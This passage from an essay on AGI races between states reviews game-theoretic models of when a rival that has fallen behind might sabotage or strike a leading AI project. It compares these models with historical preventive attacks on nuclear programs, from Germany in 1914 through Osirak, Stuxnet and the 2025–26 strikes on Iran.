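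Neither version can easily represent preventive action. The shared harm occurs only when AGI arrives, and it is equal for both countries. A preventive attack comes earlier, is meant to keep AGI from arriving, and could hurt one country more than the other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, model a moratorium between states that are not level. Each state can race, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything. Let *L* be the cost of losing control, *P* the chance that the other state wins if both pause, and *σ* the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state will then pause alongside a pausing rival if

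$$L \;\ge\; \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P - 1.$$

With *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and two equal states, each state will pause alongside its rival if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if it puts that ratio at 8.9 or more. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8, as does cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7.

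A lead lowers the leader's threshold for joining a mutual pause and raises its rival's. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both pause, it joins once the cost reaches 0.4, but the state behind joins only at 2.8. If the leader would win 88% of the time, the state behind joins only at 3.6, and for costs between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses alone while the other state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A rival that would have accepted limits at parity may therefore refuse them once the leader is well ahead. The leader could easily miss this, because its own willingness to pause has grown with its lead.

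After a pause in this model, one state still eventually wins the race to superintelligence, though it does so safely, and with *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A rival that was behind could therefore have a motive for preventive action even under a moratorium that both sides kept, but states in the model cannot attack. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" to mean a situation in which both states race because each fears that the other will build superintelligence first.

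*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models attacks between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would give the most economic growth, but the two states sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only after the model also includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

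Root's result on repeated play is the opposite of what Abraham and colleagues found, which suggests that the benefits of repetition depend heavily on the moves a model allows. The starting game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would sabotage the other even if the other cooperated. Neither state is an accommodating rival, so the game gives little support to the claim that an unneeded lead provokes sabotage.

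| Model | What the states can do | Where an attack comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or hold back | Only in the low payoff for racing |
| Abraham and colleagues | Keep to a baseline pace or accelerate | Only as part of a shared cost |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Nowhere |
| Root | Cooperate or sabotage, and in a later version strike first | As a move open to the states |
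| Patell and Guest | The leader signals, then exploits its advantage or refrains; the rival attacks or waits | As the rival's main decision |

### What the rival gains by acting

A simple rule describes when a rival that has fallen behind should attack. (The letters *p* and *c* now have new meanings.) Let

- *s* be the chance that the action works,
- *q* the chance that the leader will otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage,
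- *p* the chance that the leader will exploit it,
- *V* the rival's loss if the leader does,
- *c* the cost of acting, including any retaliation.

If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose *qpV*. Acting removes a fraction *s* of that loss, so the rival should act if

$$s\,q\,p\,V > c.$$

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative. Let *V* = 100, *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2. If the leader holds back and *q* is 0.05, the rival gains 0.5 by acting. If a race raises *q* to 0.4, the gain is 4. That is enough to justify sabotage if the rival loses 2 by carrying it out, but not a missile strike if it loses 30.

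With these values, sabotage becomes worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.2. A strike is never worthwhile, because the gain would be only 10 even if the rival were certain that the leader would get the advantage. For a strike to be worthwhile, the rival must also think badly of the leader's intentions. If *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, the gain is 36, which is enough to justify a strike.

A leader can easily get *p* wrong because it relies on what it believes about its own intentions. If it means no harm, it will put *p* near zero and conclude that the rival has nothing to gain from an attack. The rival has to rely on what it can observe, such as the leader's refusal of mutual limits. Suppose the rival starts with *p* = 0.2 and thinks an aggressive leader would refuse mutual limits 90% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time, perhaps out of distrust. After a refusal, it should raise *p* to 0.18/(0.18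 + 0.24), or about 0.43. With *q* at 0.4, the rival's gain from acting more than doubles, from 4 to 8.6. A leader that seeks an unneeded lead may thus frighten its rival both by getting closer to dominance and by seeming to want it.

The leader does not know *c* either. Suppose it thinks sabotage could cost the rival anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. With *p* back at 0.2, there would be a 5% chance of the rival acting if the leader held back and a 40% chance if it raced. Racing would add 35 percentage points, which is the cost of an unneeded lead as defined in the first section.

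The rule leaves out what happens after a failed attack. A leader that traces the sabotage to the rival may become hostile even if it would otherwise have left the rival alone. If failure raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, the rival would expect to lose 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 after acting, compared with 8 if it did nothing. Sabotage would then leave the rival worse off even if it were free. The case for sabotage therefore depends a good deal on whether the rival can keep it secret, or at least deniable.

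### Acting now or waiting

A rival can often delay its decision, and it may learn in the meantime what type of leader it faces. Suppose, again as an illustration, that *q* = 0.4, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 3. Acting now is worth 4 − 3 = 1. If the rival could instead wait a year, learn the leader's type for certain, and act only if the leader is aggressive, there is a 0.2 chance that it would act, and acting would then be worth 40*s* − 3.

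If the chance of success, *s*, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 by then, waiting is worth 0.2 × 13 = 2.6, which is better than acting now. If *s* has fallen to 0.1, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is worse than acting now. The two choices are equal when *s* falls to 0.2. If *s* falls below that, the rival has reason to attack even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader is harmless.

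The value of waiting also depends on how much the rival learns. If the rival learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 0.2, even if *s* stayed at 0.4. A leader that wants its rival to wait therefore has to reveal something about its intentions while the rival can still act on what it learns.

The leader's own precautions can prompt the rival to act sooner. If the leader's data centers are already so well protected that *s* is 0.1, the rival would lose 2.2 by acting now, so it does nothing. But if the leader announces that this protection will be ready next year, the rival gets 1 by acting now and 0.2 by waiting, so it acts. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could therefore be most dangerous while it is being built.

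Security against spies can also make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival may turn to force if it cannot keep up by stealing the leader's research. They add that very tight security probably means concentrating the work in fewer places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

### Whether a leader can prove that it is harmless

Patell and Guest adapt earlier models by Fearon and Powell to find out whether a harmless leader can show it is harmless. They assume that the leader is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless the rival attacks, and that an attack would always prevent it. The game runs as follows.

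1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which.
2. The leader chooses a signal of size *m*.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game.
4. If the rival has not attacked, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Each side loses *c* if there is an attack. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses *V*, which is more than *c*. An aggressive leader gains *G* from this, and a restrained one gains nothing. If the leader leaves its advantage unused, both sides get zero. These payoffs exclude the leader's loss from the signal, and the four versions of the game differ in when the leader incurs it.

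Suppose that the signal is a sunk cost, which the leader pays at once and never gets back. Paying such a cost can show that a state's threat to fight is serious, but not that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader will pay up to *c* to avoid the attack, while an aggressive leader will pay up to *c* + *G*, because it also keeps its chance of dominance. If *c* is 5 and *G* is 20, the restrained leader stops at 5 and the aggressive one at 25. The rival learns nothing from the payment, because an aggressive leader will pay any amount that a restrained one would and then wait for a chance to dominate. Patell and Guest reach the same result for costs that the leader will have to pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

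Tying hands means setting up a penalty that the leader suffers only if it exploits its advantage. This works if the penalty is at least as large as *G*. In the example, a penalty of 20 is enough to make an aggressive leader hold back, so the rival no longer needs to know the leader's type.

A penalty would reveal the leader's type only if an aggressive leader preferred war now to imitating a restrained one. Patell and Guest find that an aggressive leader can have this preference if it greatly fears leaving its advantage unused, for example because the rival might catch up. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 25 and the fear worth at least 5. The rival would then learn the leader's type and go to war if the leader was aggressive.

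It is hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. American voters may not want to punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country stronger. Foreign governments may be unable to punish a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think a leader that dominates by force would still give up the chance to be admired for its prosperity, but they doubt that this penalty would be large enough.

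They then suppose that a restrained leader may turn aggressive by the time it has the advantage. If the chance of this is *p*, the rival expects to lose *pV* by waiting and *c* by attacking. It holds back only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V}.$$

With *V* = 100, a rival that would lose 30 by attacking can tolerate a 30% chance that the leader turns against it, while a rival that would lose 2 can tolerate only a 2% chance.

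The limit of *c*/*V* also assumes that a leader that turns aggressive will want dominance more than it fears the penalty. If the penalty is larger than *G*, the leader will still hold back, so the change does the rival no harm. Patell and Guest seem to make this assumption, because they conclude that the costs behind a signal may no longer restrain the leader once it has the advantage.

Their condition is the decision rule for a rival that is sure of two things: the leader will gain the advantage, and an attack would prevent it. A less certain rival holds back as long as

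$$p \le \frac{c}{s\,q\,V}.$$

With *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, the tolerable chance that the leader exploits its advantage rises from 2% to 10% for sabotage that costs 2. A strike that costs 30 is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. These results support Patell and Guest's view that a rival's uncertainty makes reassurance easier. But the uncertainty may shrink as the race goes on. As *q* approaches 1, the tolerable chance for sabotage falls from 10% to 4%, so assurances that were good enough early in a race may fail near its end.

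### How the United States might reassure a rival

Patell and Guest treat the United States as the leader and propose several measures, none of which they expect to be enough alone. Some would make American aggression look less likely. For example, the United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and keep up regular talks with its adversaries. A rival will discount private assurances because they are easy to give, but regular talks provide fresh evidence when governments or their aims change. They also let the leader learn whether the rival believes it and whether the rival is considering an attack, so they may be the best protection of these measures against misjudging the rival.

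Other measures would make it harder for a president to exploit an advantage on impulse. Congress could demand consultation before any first strike and tighten the rules that let presidents delay telling it about covert action. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might not meet that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The Defense Department could also give Congress fuller reports on secret programs for weapons that AI helped design.

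Patell and Guest concede that a rival might infer from reforms of this kind that such weapons are coming. In the decision rule, the reforms would then raise *q* while lowering *p*. If *p* fell from 0.2 to 0.15 but *q* rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the rival's gain from acting would rise from 4 to 4.5. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because changing the rules for secret weapons is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

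A third approach is to restrict what the AI systems themselves will do. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a system should behave. As a weak signal, this could start soon. As a guarantee, it faces several difficulties:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
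- The rival would have to check the systems it knows about and also satisfy itself that there are no others.
- A system that respects sovereignty might help to build a successor that does not.
- Ordinary scientific research by an AI could lead to weapons that work without it.

Hardware that prevents a system from having certain abilities might solve part of this, but the technology could take several years to develop.

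Patell and Guest label their strongest proposals speculative. One is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, with the host allowed to seize or destroy them if the United States breaks its word. This creates a real penalty that does not rely on voters or world opinion. But chips that seem enormously valuable today might be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI, and a dominant United States might take them back by force. The host could respond by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

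Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or that disable themselves inside a rival's territory. The second restriction is easier to build, because a missile can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. Under another proposal, key American assets would shut down automatically after an American first strike, somewhat as United Nations sanctions on Iran were designed to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm that triggered the shutdown could be disastrous. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

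For a leader with an accommodating rival, limits on development may be easier to achieve than this much trust. In the earlier example, returning to mutual limits lowers *q* from 0.4 to 0.05. Without limits, the leader would have to lower *p* from 0.2 to 0.025 to reassure the rival as much. No measure in the near-term package seems likely to produce that much confidence in a government's future intentions. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues for restraint on both sides, along with assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest design their measures for the United States acting alone and leave joint commitments to later research, although they expect that some stronger mechanisms may require agreement.

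### Where the models are weakest

None of these models contains quite the leader that the claim is about. In Patell and Guest's game, the rival is unsure about the leader, but the leader knows exactly what the rival wants and what it would lose by attacking, so an attack can never surprise the leader. When they let types change, only the leader's type can change. But a rival that would have accepted limits at first may lose interest after several years of racing, once the officials who favored limits have lost their jobs. A leader that had assumed all along that the rival would reject limits would then be correct, though it was wrong at first, and offering limits would no longer undo its mistake.

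The models also include only one leading project. Several American companies may be close together, and wrecking one of them would leave the others. If the rival had to sabotage three companies, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of stopping all three would be 12.5%. The gain from acting would drop from 4 to 1, and the cost would roughly triple. Competition at home might protect a country from sabotage better than any promise would, although it makes restraint harder to organize. An attack on the leader could also hand the lead to a third state, or to the attacker itself, which would give the victim its own motive for preventive action. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more than two players.

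Models that treat each state as a single decision-maker leave out another way a state can blunder into an unneeded lead. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development and companies follow. If companies set the pace, a state can race without its government deciding to. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party in the United States also has to think about the next presidential election, so it may choose policies that make little sense for the country in the long run.

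All the payoffs are guesses. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% risk of catastrophe from surveys of AI researchers, but mention that median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, and gave the smaller head start that their model pairs with a smaller risk, a mutual pause between two equal states would be stable only if they put the cost of losing control at 2.9 or more, instead of 1.6. The decision rule is just as sensitive to guesses. With *q* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.2, a strike costing 30 is worthwhile only if *V* is above 750, and nobody can show whether a frightened government would value its survival at 100 or 1,000. The order in which actions become worthwhile is less sensitive. As long as sabotage costs much less than a strike and is not much less likely to work, a growing lead will make sabotage worthwhile first, whatever *V* is.

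## The historical record of preventive attack

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state attacked nuclear sites or materials in a country that had no nuclear weapons. Most of the attackers were already at war with the target. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) identifies only two peacetime strikes as of January 2012, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

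Fuhrmann's survey covers ten states whose nuclear programs someone attacked, or seriously considered attacking, before the state had nuclear weapons. Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria were attacked, and none of them is known to have built a bomb. The other six (China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa) were not attacked, and all of them built one. Attackers tended to pick the programs that were easier to stop, so this pattern doesn't show that attacks work. Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked Germany's supply of heavy water from 1942 to 1944, but investigators found at the end of the war that the Germans had never been close to a bomb. Iraq's program ended only after a large war and years of inspections.

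### Germany and Russia in 1914

In 1914 Germany's generals expected their military position to weaken within about three years. That year Russia adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilize, so faster railways threatened to make the plan useless. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

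Germany could have enlarged its army again, as it had in 1913, or tried to loosen the ties between Russia, France and Britain. After the assassination of the Austrian heir in June 1914, it could also have restrained Austria-Hungary. Instead it backed an Austrian attack on Serbia and accepted the risk that Russia would fight.

Historians still dispute how much fear drove Germany's decision to go to war in 1914. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war to make their country dominant in Europe, and that they had been preparing for one since December 1912, when Moltke told the Kaiser that it was best to fight soon. Fischer's critics reply that few preparations followed that meeting. Gerhard Ritter, his main opponent, put more weight on fear and on rigid military planning. More recently, Christopher Clark has spread responsibility across all the great powers. Theobald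 von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, reportedly conceded in 1918 that it had been, in a certain sense, a preventive war.

If Fischer is right, Russian growth affected when Germany fought more than whether it fought, and a Russian offer to arm more slowly might not have kept the peace. If Ritter is closer to the truth, such an offer could have done a great deal to keep it. The evidence probably supports a mixture of the two views. German leaders had ambitions, but they might have postponed them if waiting had favored Germany.

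Russian ministers had discussed seizing the Turkish Straits in the event of a European war, but historians have not found a Russian decision to attack Germany once the rearmament was complete. So Germany may have fought to avoid a war that Russia had not planned. Its fear could still have been rational, because a commitment problem requires only that a stronger Russia might have changed its mind. But the attack also made an enemy of Britain. An essay from the History News Network argues that it persuaded undecided Britons that Germany was aggressive and had to be stopped. A declining state that considers only its rival's strength will underestimate the risk of creating new enemies by attacking.

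### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Israel feared that Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, would give Saddam Hussein the material for several bombs. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on it should have made it difficult to use for weapons.

Israel tried other means before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Fuhrmann reports that in 1977 Israel proposed joint strikes to Iran, which was not interested. In 1979 explosives damaged parts for the reactor in a French warehouse, and most accounts attribute this to Israel. Iranian jets hit Osirak in September 1980, after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. The Israeli air force destroyed the reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

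Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Fuhrmann and Kreps also find some benefit in the raid, since France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterwards. But according to Harvard's Belfer Center, the attack led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and Iraq was on the threshold of success when the Gulf War interrupted it. Both accounts may be correct, since the raid removed one route to a bomb but gave Saddam a stronger motive to find another.

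The new program was also harder to attack. In 1991 American aircraft missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. In the earlier decision rule, the first attack lowered *s*, the chance that the next one would work.

By 2003 the American government feared a nuclear weapons program that Iraq no longer had. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* classifies the invasion of Iraq that year as a preventive war to stop Saddam from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States could have continued with sanctions and air patrols, or given more time to the United Nations inspectors, who had returned in November 2002. Two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. President George W. Bush invaded anyway, and American forces found only old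 and mostly unusable chemical munitions.

American investigators concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear program after 1991 but hoped to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended. He had also kept his weapons status ambiguous to deter Iran. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good example of the attack on suspicion that Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts. Saddam's reasons for ambiguity add to the danger of such attacks, because a state can have good reasons to let one enemy believe it is strong even when this frightens another. An AI leader might likewise alarm a rival by exaggerating its progress to investors or allies.

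### Iran from sabotage to open war

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while sending normal readings to the operators. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has acknowledged it. Both governments feared that Iran would soon be able to build a bomb. According to the same accounts, the Bush administration preferred sabotage to an air strike and hoped it would also dissuade Israel from launching one.

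Outside experts estimated that the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, kept enriching uranium, and did not start a war in response. The sabotage thus did the attackers little harm but set Iran back only briefly, which is roughly what the models predict of a worried rival's first action.

American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, though it continued to enrich uranium. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran then expanded its program, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

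In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists. The United States joined nine days later and bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The campaign was preventive because Iran was not about to attack and Israel chose the time, though Israeli officials called it preemptive. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the first Israeli strikes. Israel's government argued that Iran's stock of uranium would let Iran build a weapon too quickly for anybody to respond.

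The bombing badly damaged the plants, but inspectors afterwards could not confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched another, larger surprise attack. They killed several senior officials, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at targets that eventually included commercial data centers.

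The Trump administration's reasons for the second war included an imminent Iranian threat, the expectation that Iran would retaliate against American forces after an Israeli attack, the danger of an Iranian bomb and the hope of bringing the opposition to power. Only the fear of a future bomb is clearly preventive, so the war is poor evidence of what that fear alone would lead a government to do. But the eight months between the two campaigns illustrate that an attacker who only delays a rival has to be ready to attack again, and that the target has more reason to hide what it has left.

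In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than the media implied, because Iran had spread its program over many sites and had the experts to rebuild it. Neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran either, and they found that such a history was typically necessary for an attack. Israel did attack in 2025, but this may still fit the pattern they found, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024 and so had the violent history that was missing in 2012.

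### Attacks that the United States decided against

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many Americans expected the Soviet Union to become far more dangerous once it had them too. The mathematician John von Neumann and several senior air force officers favored war before that happened. Support for preventive war seems to have peaked after the monopoly ended. In July 1950, just after the Korean War began, 14% of Americans told Gallup they wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union at once.

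President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive wars as "weapons of dictators". The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* cites this as evidence of a strong moral objection, along with NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that called the idea repugnant to many Americans. But privately, in a January 1952 journal entry, Truman wrote of an ultimatum threatening to eliminate Moscow, Beijing and other cities. He never sent it. In May 1954, advisers to the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. President Eisenhower had raised the question himself several times, but that autumn he approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

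Practical limits, as well as moral objections, restrained the United States from attacking. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and NSC-68 estimated that even in 1950 an atomic attack would not by itself force Moscow to surrender. Soviet troops could then have overrun much of Western Europe. The American government also overestimated how long it had to act before the Soviet Union built its own bomb. In the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

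Joseph Stalin faced a rival that had atomic bombs when he had none, and he could not know how the Americans would use them once they had hundreds. But he had almost no means of attacking the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made the material for the bombs. He ordered a crash program of his own, helped by spies inside the American one, and kept a large army in the middle of Europe. Catching up was the better choice because it had a good chance of success, while an attack had little.

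The United States also considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear program. President John F. Kennedy worried that communist China would behave more aggressively with a bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options Kennedy's government considered included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear sites. American diplomats also sounded out Moscow in 1963, but Soviet leaders showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later.

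Fuhrmann thinks the expected military costs explain much of this restraint. A State Department study had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power. Later events supported this judgment. On the day of its first test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. By 1972 it was cooperating with the United States against the Soviet Union, which had considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969. An American attack in 1964 would have made that cooperation very unlikely.

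Expected condemnation also held governments back, though they sometimes misjudged it. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and then called it off, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 Bush declined Israel's request that the United States bomb a Syrian reactor. He thought the US air force could destroy it easily but that bombing without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself, and few leaders objected.

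### What the statistical studies measure

Case histories show that fear of a power shift can lead to an attack, but not how often it does. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimates that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. He counts a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His data don't cover how imminent the threat was, so he cannot separate the two types. His rule could also miss a war started by an ambitious state that feared decline, a description that may fit Germany in 1914.

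The attackers in these preemptive and preventive wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked. By contrast, attackers that wanted to overturn the status quo had at least twice the power of their victims. Lindley takes this as a sign that the preemptive and preventive attackers were desperate. If so, a weak rival may still attack, though few of the wars he studied involved a target with nuclear weapons.

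His 29% is a share of wars, about 23 of them, not a share of power shifts. There is no agreed count of dangerous shifts, so the rate at which they lead to war is unknown. It would be one in ten if the 23 wars arose from 230 shifts, and one in a hundred if they arose from 2,300.

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, tried to compare states that had the motive with states that did not. He found the motive in many pairs of states that went to war, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both findings can be true if the motive is also common among states that stay at peace. If it were present in 60% of warring pairs and 60% of peaceful ones, it would appear in most histories of war, but its presence would not help predict war.

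Bell and Johnson reached a more favorable result in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They argue that a test needs to measure how leaders expect power to shift, because a state attacks over what it thinks will happen. They built a statistical model that forecasts a state's future chance of winning a war, and used the forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that when one state in a pair has a rising forecast chance of winning, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it. This approach fits the theory better than measuring past changes in power, but leaders did not have the model and may have expected something different. The direction of the result supports the claim about preventive war, but wars are rare, so even a large proportional increase can leave the probability of war small in any particular case.

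Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that a government seriously considered but didn't carry out. An attack counts as seriously considered if a leader authorized it, if a government asked another for help with it, or if leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for it in private. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had previously been in violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

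The entry for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* in FORRT's database of replications gives a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. It does not specify whether the outcome is an attack or the serious consideration of one. If the model is a logistic regression, earlier conflict multiplies the odds of that outcome by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 124. The effect is probably large, but there are too few data to estimate its size precisely. A second team reran the original code on the original data and got the same coefficient, which rules out a computing error but adds no new cases.

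Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred states. That is hard to reconcile with the American decisions not to attack China and the Indian decision not to attack Pakistan. Perhaps the prospect of retaliation rarely stops a government from considering an attack but often stops it from carrying one out. The data include so few attacks that a statistical test could easily miss this effect on whether attacks are carried out.

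Sobek, Foster and Robison studied militarized conflict in general, not only attacks on nuclear sites. They expected an unfinished nuclear program to give other states an opportunity and a reason to settle disputes by force, and their cross-national data support this. However, some attacks on nuclear sites would probably have happened even without a weapons program. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

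### Cases that leave no attack to count

All of these studies have a selection problem. States that foresee a preventive attack often cancel the program or accept limits, as Chadefaux observes, and there may be no record that anyone was close to war. The attacks on record happened after bargaining and deterrence had already failed.

In 1994 the American government was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear program, as William Perry, the defense secretary at the time, later confirmed. There was no attack because the two governments reached an agreement that froze the program for some years. A study that recorded only wars would therefore treat North Korea in 1994 like a state that nobody had thought of attacking.

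Suppose 100 power shifts are large enough to frighten a rival. In 60 of them, the two states agree on limits. In another 30, the rival wants to attack but cannot do so without unacceptable consequences. It attacks in 5 of the remaining 10. The rival therefore attacks in 5% of all the shifts, 12.5% of the 40 without an agreement, and 50% of the 10 in which it also has an acceptable way to attack.

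A state that seeks an unneeded lead has passed up an agreement its rival would have accepted, so the 12.5% figure fits its situation better than the 5%. Historical averages that include settled cases would understate its risk of being attacked. But a state may also race because its rival could not attack without suffering more harm than it could bear. The United States and China each have nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, which would put many of their disputes among the 30.

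The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, because governments publicize their attacks and keep quiet about the plans they reject. Discussions of attacking China's program became public only when officials opened the files decades later. Other governments, including China's, have opened fewer files. Fuhrmann's list therefore probably undercounts near-attacks and overstates the share of serious plans that led to an attack.

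### Whether AI projects resemble these targets

The states whose nuclear programs were attacked were mostly weaker than their attackers, and almost none had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's one example of an attack on a nuclear-armed state's program comes from a war in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, and the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither did. None of these cases is a precedent for a Chinese strike on American data centers or an American strike on Chinese ones.

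The attackers could also find the sites they needed to destroy. Israel had to destroy only one building in Iraq, the Osirak reactor, and one in Syria. Large AI data centers are easy to see, but a leading country has many of them, and a company can copy a trained model to another site, which is impossible with a reactor. Iran's dispersed program is a better comparison than Osirak, and the two campaigns against it in eight months suggest how hard it is to be sure that such a program has been destroyed. An AI developer that lost a data center would also keep its researchers and most of its methods.

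Stuxnet is the closest precedent for an early move against an AI project. It was deniable, did little harm outside the Iranian enrichment plant it targeted, and did not lead directly to war. But Iran could not threaten its attackers with nuclear retaliation, so its mild response is weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond to sabotage. A major power that lost an expensive training run might well retaliate in kind.

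Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. This pattern may mainly reflect what democracies fear, since most of the attackers outside the Iran–Iraq War were democracies. Egypt, Pakistan and the Soviet Union all considered attacking nuclear programs in countries with elected governments. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that an American AI lead would alarm China less than a Chinese lead would alarm the United States. The finding on earlier violence is harder to dismiss. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but whether that war still affects their governments' fears is uncertain.

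None of these cases has quite the structure of an unneeded lead.

| Power shift | State that feared it | Its attitude to mutual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Russian rearmament, to 1914 | Germany | Opposed a Russian proposal to freeze armies in 1899 |
| Iraqi nuclear program, 1981 | Israel | Offered none, and is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons already |
| Suspected Iraqi weapons, 2003 | United States | Demanded that Iraq alone disarm |
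| Iranian nuclear program, to 2026 | Israel and the United States | Washington accepted limits on Iran in 2015 and withdrew in 2018 |
| American atomic arsenal, 1945–1949 | Soviet Union | Proposed a ban in 1946 but rejected the American plan for inspection |
| Chinese bomb, 1964 | United States | Offered a partial test ban, but kept its own arsenal |

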